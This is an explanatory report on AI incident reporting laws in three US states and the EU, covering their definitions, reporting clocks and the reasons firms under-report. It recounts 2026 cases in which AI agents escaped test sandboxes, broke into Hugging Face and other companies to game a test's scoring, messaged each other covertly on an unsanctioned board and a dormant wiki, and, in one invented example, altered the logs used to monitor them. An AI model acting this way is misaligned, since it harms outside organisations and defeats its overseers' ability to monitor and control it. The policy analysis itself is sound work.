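# Incident reporting deadlines for AI developers and why firms under-report

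## What an incident report is and how events fail to become reports

Incident reporting laws for AI developers require companies that train the most capable AI models to tell a government agency about serious failures within a fixed time. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and allows 15 days. New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours when their laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty. All of these rules rely on the company that had the failure to notice it, work out what it was and report it. Other industries have relied on self-reporting for decades, and reports there have also come late or not at all.

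An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or bypasses a limit set on it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI said that its AI agents (models that act on computers instead of only answering questions) had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent trying to bypass the same controls and failing.

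There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an incident as an event with actual harm that someone can link to an AI system's behaviour. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses. US federal guidance uses a third term, "control incident", for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that defeat its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside gets hurt. The laws use narrower terms still, "critical safety incident" in the three US states and "serious incident" in the EU. A company does not have to report an event that falls outside the legal definition.

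The state laws apply to frontier developers. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, affiliates included. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two definitions. It requires every frontier developer to report, but the clause that sets fines for not reporting (up to $1 million the first time, $3 million after that) covers only the large ones.

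The legal model for AI incident reporting comes from data breach law. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring businesses to tell people when an intruder had obtained their unencrypted personal data, and every other state eventually followed. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, added a duty to report to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, and California's governor vetoed a strict frontier AI bill, SB 1047. The governor signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. New York's RAISE Act set a 72-hour deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* singles out as a marked departure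 from California's 15 days. The print version of their alert dates the final text to 27 March 2026. Congress has passed no equivalent, but Illinois became the third state to do so on 6 July 2026, with an act that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as modelled largely on the other two.

### Telling the regulator, the victim or the public

A report to a regulator is easy to confuse with two other messages that may follow an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, lists notifying government, coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly as separate tasks. "Super intelligence" is the current federal term for AI.

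The regulator's version is short and private. New York's form will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and is exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The public will first see anonymised totals in a yearly summary that starts in 2028. California also exempts its reports from public records requests, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

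Notifying victims has a more practical use, since people who know their password was stolen can change it. All 50 states require such notice when certain kinds of personal data are breached. New York's AI reporting rules have no comparable requirement, so if an agent breaks into another firm's servers, the developer may have to tell the state, but the rules don't require anyone to tell the firm.

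Public disclosure has its own rules. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must publish a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Merken and Scarcella found no broad US duty for AI developers to publish dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. Investors never see confidential reports, so a company worried about their reaction has no reason to fear the report itself, though it may still fear leaks and lawsuits.

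### Warning, learning and blame

Governments want these reports so they can get warnings in time to act, learn how such failures happen, and hold someone responsible. New York's legislators put warning first, writing in their findings about keeping authorities promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, focus on learning and accountability. They observe that few systems achieve both, because the two goals usually require opposite designs.

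Suppose that on a Friday night a model under test escapes its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and copies passwords from a cloud provider. By Saturday morning the engineers know little more than that. To serve as a warning, their report should go out at once, even if it contains mistakes, to someone who can call the cloud provider. Three weeks later they find that a manager had switched off a monitor because it slowed the tests down. This is the most useful finding for other labs, since some of them probably have a slow monitor too. But a state attorney general would use it against the lab in court, so the lab's lawyers will want to cut it from the report. If the state promises not to punish the lab, the finding stays in, but the lab faces no penalty for what happened. If the state keeps the threat of punishment, the lab will describe the cause only as "a configuration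 issue".

Aviation handles this by giving the jobs to different agencies, and Wei and Heim think AI might need several single-purpose systems as well. US states have mostly combined the jobs instead. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that in Illinois the same 72-hour report goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the lab in the example would also be reporting to a prosecutor. New York's office is the only recipient of the report there, but it must consider passing it to the attorney general.

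Purpose is one of seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's framework for describing any reporting system. Applied to New York's act, it comes out roughly like this:

| Dimension | Options | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Early warning (not one of the two options), backed by fines |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers must report and the public may, to one state office |
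| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, plus tampering with or theft of a model that leads to injury |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly actual harm, with one category for deception by a model |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential: the office knows the company's name, the public does not |
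| What happens next | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review, possible transfer to other agencies, yearly summary |

The level of risk at which a law requires reporting probably does the most to limit which incidents the state learns about. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. AI failures may not follow the same proportions, but if they come close, a law that mostly collects reports of deaths and injuries will miss nearly all the incidents that could have warned of them.

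### From event to report

Even an event that the law plainly covers must go through five steps inside the company before it becomes a report. A person or a piece of software must detect it. Someone must recognise it as an AI failure rather than an ordinary bug or a human intruder, and then pass it up to the people who handle legal duties. They must judge it reportable, and someone must then file the report.

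Automated monitors leave many incidents for people to detect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services. An AI agent evading its controls may be harder to detect because it might hide what it is doing. The figure also leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors caught.

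Recognizing an incident can take careful investigation. Under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA use, an agent's action counts as a control incident if the agent took it unprompted, but not if it was following instructions planted by an attacker. The network logs might look identical in both cases. An analyst with hundreds of other alerts to review could reasonably close the ticket as a misconfigured script. A standard scheme for classifying AI incidents might help, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the field has none.

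An event can also go unreported because employees don't tell the company. Fear of being identified, and of reprisal or a damaged reputation afterwards, is a main reason why individuals don't report, according to the studies that Wei and Heim review. The fear persists even in anonymous systems. It also affects a company's internal reporting when the law requires the company to send named reports on to the government, so the present mandates could discourage the internal reports they depend on. California's law tries to counter this by protecting whistleblowers and by requiring large developers to offer staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations.

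At the fourth step, the lawyers read the definition of a reportable incident, and an unclear or careless definition gives them room to decide against reporting. Wei and Heim describe how, when state breach laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. The exemption made sense only if the data stayed unreadable, but a thief with the key could read it.

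Filing can be difficult because a single event may fall under the rules of California, New York, Illinois and the EU at once, each with its own recipient and deadline.

Small losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose that 1,000 events occur that a regulator would want to know about, and that each step lets through 80% of what reaches it. The company detects 800 events and recognises 640 as AI failures. Staff refer 512 to the lawyers, who judge about 410 reportable, and the company reports 328. About two thirds of the events go unreported, though nobody decided to conceal anything. Perfecting one step, say by making sure that companies file everything they judge reportable, raises the share reported only from 33% to 41%. To get 90% of events reported, each step would have to let through about 98%. These numbers are invented, and real rates will differ between steps and between events,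 since a disaster surely gets reported more often than an oddity.

The agency can't easily work out the number of events from the number of reports. Its 328 reports could equally come from 410 events and a reporting rate of 80%. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts mix together how readily people report, how widely they use AI and how often that use does harm. If the count doubles the next year, the models may have become more dangerous, the companies may have found more customers, or one company may have hired enough people to read its alerts.

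### Four kinds of missing report

To the agency, silence is silence. The reasons behind it differ a good deal, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some events go unreported because the company doesn't detect them. A bigger fine has no direct effect on these, since the company doesn't know it has anything to report, and the fine may even discourage the company from looking. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so a developer that avoids learning also avoids the deadline. Better monitoring would help, and so would having outsiders look for incidents.

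Other events are known inside the company but are not legally reportable. Merken and Scarcella give the example of a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing, with no data breach, no effect on investors and no harm to consumers. The company may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly. The behaviour would not necessarily count as a critical safety incident either. If it does not, the company has complied with the law, and the fault lies in how the law defines an incident.

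A late report can still teach other labs something and support a fine, but it may be worthless as a warning. Many events that stall during internal escalation probably become late reports. For example, an analyst closes a ticket, somebody reopens it two months later, and the lawyers start arguing about when the company "knew".

Finally, a company may know about the event, know that it must report it, and keep quiet. People usually mean this when they talk about under-reporting, and it is where fear of losing investors or customers matters most directly. These cases are also the hardest to count, because outsiders don't learn about events that are successfully concealed.

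Outsiders can almost never tell these apart. After the Hugging Face break-in, according to Merken and Scarcella, outside researchers identified further incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. Such a discovery shows, at most, that the event happened. To find out whether the developer missed it, thought the law didn't cover it, was still investigating or had chosen to say nothing, the researchers would need the company's own logs and messages, which they would not normally have.

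## Which AI events must be reported, and which ones were

In the United States a developer's lawyers have one definition to read. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research institute LawAI, note that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a "critical safety incident" identically. An event has to fit at least one of four categories:

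| Category | What has to happen | Actual harm needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | A "catastrophic risk" comes true, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Yes |
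| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | No |

Under the harm requirement, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report until the stolen model led to an injury. Arnold and Llerena call the bar exceptionally high for such a basic, low-cost report. They also point out that the government would learn little from a law limited to mass harm. It would already know about an incident that killed 50 people, for example, without a report from the developer.

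California's statute limits "catastrophic risk" by cause as well as by size. The risk must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most ordinary product harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot persuaded a diabetic to stop taking insulin and he died, the developer would have nothing to report unless someone could describe the death as the result of lost control.

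### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, disclosed a significant breach of its systems. It said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own agents.

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. They used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers instead of solving the tasks. As far as anyone can tell, no human told them to do it.

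Later findings changed this picture somewhat. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated more by learning how OpenAI scored the test than by stealing the answer key. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws a similar conclusion from technical details presented at the Black Hat security conference, which showed a collective of model instances sharing exploits rather than a single rogue agent.

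Of the three states, only California had a reporting law in force at the time. Three of its reporting categories require harm, and they don't apply because nobody was physically injured and the financial damage was limited. One of the three is loss of control, although most people would use that phrase to describe what happened. Only the deception category could still apply, and Arnold and Llerena examine it element by element.

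The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information, which looks like cheating their developer. But Arnold and Llerena suggest the agents may simply have used every available means to complete the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's message board somewhat strengthens the case for deception, since agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had a channel it had not approved. Still, using an unapproved channel is different from trying to mislead someone, and the statute contains no test for determining when software is doing so.

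The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, so a company lawyer could argue that this requirement wasn't met. But Arnold and Llerena think it arguably was, because the test was built around a specific task in a closed environment and, to their knowledge, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

They regard the remaining element, that the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as the hardest to satisfy. An AI that can attack on its own has more potential to do damage, they argue, but so does almost any AI that has become more capable, and a break-in with limited losses is much less serious than 50 deaths. This may be a little too generous to the developer. The statute's list of catastrophic causes includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and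 the agents did both. The element also concerns what the event reveals about future risk, so the small size of the actual damage doesn't determine whether it is met. But "increased" needs a baseline, and the definition doesn't supply one. If OpenAI already believed that its models could do this, it could say that the break-in had demonstrated nothing new.

An incident is reportable only if it meets all three elements. A lawyer who thought each was 70% likely to be met, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of a reportable incident at about a third. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the laws arguably do not cover the break-in. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' reporting threshold. By then, Anthropic and Google had also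 disclosed break-ins by their own models.

A more basic objection to the deception category is that a developer can't tell whether it applies without investigating first. Arnold and Llerena note that after OpenAI's first announcement it was still unclear, among other things, how strong the sandbox was, what the prompts said and whether they put heavy pressure on the agents to succeed, whether OpenAI had trained these models to refuse harmful requests or used versions that comply with anything, and how hard it was to stop them. They argue that a law shouldn't require such information before the first report, because reports exist to produce it. As the category stands, a developer that never establishes whether its agents were hiding something has a better argument for not reporting than one that finds out they were.

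### The same break-in under EU law

In a July 2025 survey, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the EU. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. They must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider filing a report an admission of wrongdoing.

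Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. As DLA Piper (2025) sets it out, an AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Where harm has occurred, the EU threshold is much lower than the American one. One serious injury is enough, even if the AI contributed only indirectly, so the insulin case above would plausibly qualify. But the EU list has no counterpart to the deception category. Read on its own, it covers only events that had consequences, so it would not include an agent that deceived its developer for a month and was then switched off.

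Many of the terms are vague, as DLA Piper complains. The Commission has drafted guidance on some of them. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft counts a violation of fundamental rights only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. Discriminatory recruitment software is one example. The draft covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so for developers of general-purpose models it only hints at how the Commission interprets the terms.

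The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although Fischer and Presta stress that the guidelines are not binding. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for reporting these breaches. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed it in full.

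Whether the Hugging Face break-in meets the harm element depends on which text one reads. It is hard to place under Article 3(49) alone, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure went down and the known losses were limited. It counts as a cybersecurity breach under the guidelines and the code, and a fairly major one.

A second obstacle, unrelated to harm, is that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. Küsters therefore concludes that the most consequential AI security incident to date probably falls outside the reporting regime. There are at least two objections to this conclusion. First, GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and if OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, the exemption might not cover its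 share of the attack. Second, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory. OpenAI had intended to keep its test contained, but it would be strange to exempt a test that ended on another company's servers and not a deliberate field trial.

Legal writers have not agreed on whether the break-in was reportable under the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for what looks like the opposite claim, that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably wouldn't cover the attack. A lawyer could hold both views by finding that the harms listed in Article 3(49) fit the attack badly and then relying on the Commission's broader reading. But citing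 the article as authority that OpenAI had no duty to report would misstate its conclusion.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but this doesn't show what the company thought the law required. Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI conceded nothing by reporting it, and the company would have struggled to explain its silence to a regulator that was about to gain the power, on 2 August, to fine it.

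### RubyGems and the German-language website

Two other events, both from May 2026, are more informative about how OpenAI reads the duty, because neither was public at the time.

Independent security researchers revealed one of them on 11 September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident"), they said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report.

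OpenAI's version leaves little to report, but if the researchers are right, an agent tried to break into a service that other programmers depend on, which is at least a near miss. Even then, it might not be a serious incident under Article 3(49), since nobody has shown that the attempt did any harm. Euractiv infers from OpenAI's choices that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, but concedes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

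The other event took place on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages there, according to *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the site had been dormant and that the agents used it for two months to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers found the messages. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had acted in ways nobody intended. By then, Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks without saying anything publicly.

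Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported this incident to the AI Office. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that it had, and that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Both accounts seem to go back to the same remarks by Regnier, who warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". In The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he says only that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could mean a report on the German site or the earlier one on Hugging Face. Even if the Reuters version is correct, a report on events in the spring that arrived around the time the press found out would have given the AI Office little warning.

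It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to file a report. Nobody stole data from the site, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code of practice sets deadlines for several kinds of incident, but not this one. The American definition is slightly more likely to cover it, because thousands of agents that ignore their instructions and talk where their developer isn't looking could be subverting the developer's monitoring. But the developer could argue that a message board for bots demonstrates no catastrophic risk, and that argument would probably succeed.

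In all three cases, someone other than OpenAI gave the first public account. The victim disclosed the Hugging Face case, and outside researchers disclosed the RubyGems and German site cases. On 16 September, OpenAI tried to improve its reporting by publishing further cases of misalignment and an internal framework meant to make reporting faster.

### What the AI Office did

The AI Office had not opened an investigation in the legal sense by 6 December, though news coverage used the word more loosely. The Brussels Times reported on 7 September that the Commission was investigating the German site, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as under investigation, and Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. These descriptions are fair in the ordinary sense of the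 word, since officials were asking questions.

The EU had sent requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews account that OpenAI and Anthropic had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Anthropic was involved because one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they can't break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and monitoring of how people use the models.

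*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report in which a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It had to ask for the number of incidents even though the reporting duty exists so that the AI Office already has that number.

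Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission itself said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might treat the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research, rather than as failures to report. It would then not have to argue about whether an incident was "serious" enough, but the research exemption would still be an obstacle because both break-ins happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend over such cases. If the exemption holds, a company could have no duty to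 assess risks or report incidents for the models that outsiders know least about.

Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to have the Commission follow the requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The groups added that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

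### How wide the trigger should be

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA offers an example of a wider trigger. It defines a "control incident" by uninstructed actions that defeat the operator's controls, and doesn't require deception or a finding about catastrophic risk. It also defines near misses. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits the definition of a control incident, and the German site probably does too, if OpenAI had meant to keep those agents apart. Whether the RubyGems incident fits depends on whose account is true.

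Even this definition leaves some cases unclear. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the evaluation. This could be described as acting without instructions or as following instructions but on the wrong targets. A company that chooses the second description can treat the event as outside the definition. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company can also record an event internally as a control incident and not report it, without breaking any rule.

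A legislature could copy the federal definition into a binding law. The main argument against this is that the agency would receive too many reports. Arnold and Llerena mention an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, often elaborately. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer runs five million agent tasks a month, and that in one of every 10,000 the agent makes a serious attempt to get around a restriction. If the law required a report for each attempt, that developer would file 500 a month. If an official needed a day to read and follow up each report, the agency would need about 25 people for that developer alone. An agency that started with five people would soon be skimming reports, and could miss another incident like the one at Hugging Face. Companies could also over-report on purpose, because a developer that files everything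 can't be accused of hiding anything.

A narrow trigger produces few enough reports that somebody will read them, but it lets a company legally stay silent about a break-in. On the evidence of 2026, such silence is a more pressing problem in the American states than a flood of reports, since it is doubtful that any of the year's known breakouts had to be reported there. Flooding is still a prediction, because nobody has yet run a broad mandatory trigger for frontier AI and counted the reports.

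Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports on more kinds of event when the reports themselves are short. A law that requires only a date and a short summary, as the state laws do, could cover many kinds of event and keep today's narrow categories for longer and more burdensome disclosures. They would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even when no harm follows. For other events, they want reporting to depend on how much the event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

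This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in on every count. But "unexpected" has a familiar weakness as a legal test, which is that the developer knows what it expected and the agency doesn't. A company that has watched its models cheat for a year can truthfully say that it expected another attempt. The most experienced developers would then have the least to report, even though their observations would be the most useful to everyone else.

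A trigger that depends on visible facts would leave less room for this. A law could require a report whenever an agent under test gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer. No one would have to decide what the agent intended or what the event implied about catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and so would Google's, since guessing a password doesn't give anyone permission to use it. But anyone can write on DSEwiki, so the agents there may never have had unauthorised access to anything. To cover that case, the law would have to refer to the boundary the developer had set, for instance by requiring a report of any contact with an outside system that the test was not supposed to reach. That version could encourage developers to set loose boundaries to avoid reporting.

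Arnold and Llerena address a related incentive problem. If a company must report only what its risk assessments uncover, and no rule sets how thorough those assessments must be, it can most easily avoid reporting by doing them badly. They would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that no company is punished for assessing thoroughly. Anonymous, combined reports suit the hundreds of minor attempts in the example above, which are useful mainly as a trend, but not a break-in, because an official may need to call the company that night.

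Arnold and Llerena would accept slower, periodic reports for most events and reserve rapid notice for severe ones. California already does something similar by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Periodic reports reduce the burden on developers and avoid a rush before a product launch, but they lose most of the value of a warning. Arnold and Llerena include events like the Hugging Face break-in among those that could wait. That is debatable, because the agents had got out through a previously unknown flaw, and other organisations running the same software would have wanted to hear about it quickly.

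They don't expect any legislature to get the definition right the first time, so they want agencies to have limited power to revise it, and investigative powers to obtain details that a short summary leaves out. Developers may object that they can't build a compliance system around a definition that keeps changing, but the models' behaviour is changing too. An escape from a sandbox was startling in July 2026, and by the end of September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests. An agency that can amend its list could stop collecting the kinds of event it already understands and add new ones without waiting for new legislation.

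## How the reporting clock works

A reporting deadline has three parts: the event that starts the clock, the time allowed after it, and any further reports required. Law firms' summaries of the American AI acts mostly compare the time allowed, because figures such as 72 hours and 15 days are easy to compare. The starting event can matter more, and it is the part a company can most easily influence.

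### Where the count starts

The reporting clock can start at any of four points. Occurrence is when the incident happens. Discovery is when someone at the company finds it. Reasonable belief is when the company knows enough that a sensible person would think a reportable incident had happened, even if nobody there has drawn that conclusion. Determination is when the company decides that the event was a reportable incident.

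The events that could start a reporting clock can be weeks apart, as an invented example shows. On Monday 4 January 2027, an AI agent at a lab secretly edits the logs that the lab uses to monitor it. On 11 January, an engineer notices that the logs are inconsistent and opens a ticket. By 14 January, she has recovered the original entries and can show that the agent removed them to hide what it was doing. The lab's incident committee meets on 8 February and decides that this was a critical safety incident.

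| Count starts at | Date | 72-hour report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 4 January | 7 January | 19 January |
| Discovery | 11 January | 14 January | 26 January |
| Reasonable belief | 14 January | 17 January | 29 January |
| Determination | 8 February | 11 February | 23 February |

The report would be due on 26 January under a 15-day limit that runs from discovery, and on 11 February under a 72-hour limit that runs from the determination. The 72-hour limit sounds stricter, but its deadline falls more than two weeks later.

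If the clock started when the incident occurred, the 72-hour report would be due four days before anyone noticed the incident. This would push labs to detect incidents faster, but it would also penalise them for not reporting incidents they didn't know about. None of the laws below starts the clock at occurrence.

It can be unclear when a lab discovered an incident. The engineer who opened the ticket on 11 January had discovered some odd logs. A lawyer could argue that the lab discovered a critical safety incident only on 14 January, when it knew what the agent had done, or even on 8 February. A developer in California could try this argument because the state's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) puts it.

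Reasonable belief is harder to postpone because it depends on what the company knew, not on what it decided. An investigator who reads the ticket history a year later can point to 14 January. A company and its regulator can still disagree about how many facts are enough and who has to learn them. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, reports that OpenAI is using its own AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour. If one of those models flagged an incident on Monday and no employee opened the flag until Thursday, a regulator would probably say the company learned of it on Monday, and the company would say Thursday. The reporting sections of the New York and Illinois acts don't address this question.

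### Delaying by not deciding

With a determination start, the company controls when the clock starts. The lab in the example gained 25 days between 14 January and 8 February without anyone lying. The committee may have had a full agenda, asked for a second forensic report, or waited for outside lawyers, all of which are defensible. If the committee never meets, the clock never starts, so the company can leave the incident unreported without missing the deadline.

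The state definition of a critical safety incident makes slow decisions easy to justify. A developer that suspects deception has to judge whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which reasonable people could debate for a month. Similarly, if an agent under test guessed its way into another company's systems because it mistook them for part of the test, the developer could know about the intrusion on the first day and still take weeks to decide whether the agent had exceeded its instructions.

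Two existing rules limit this kind of delay. The four-business-day rule for US-listed companies, Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Form 8-K, also requires them to decide whether a cyber incident is material "without unreasonable delay after discovery". Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, a bank must report an IT incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

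The cap is easier to enforce because nobody has to argue about what delay is reasonable. If the lab in the example had 72 hours from its determination but never more than 15 days from discovery, its report would be due by 26 January at the latest, no matter what the committee did.

### The deadlines for AI developers

| Rule | Event | Time allowed | Counted from | Further reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
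| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Optional amendment |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Optional amendment |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Optional amendment |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | None specified |
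| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | None specified |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Updates at least every four weeks until resolved, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
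| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system: critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | 2 days | Awareness of the incident | A complete report may follow an incomplete one |
| | Death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same | Same |

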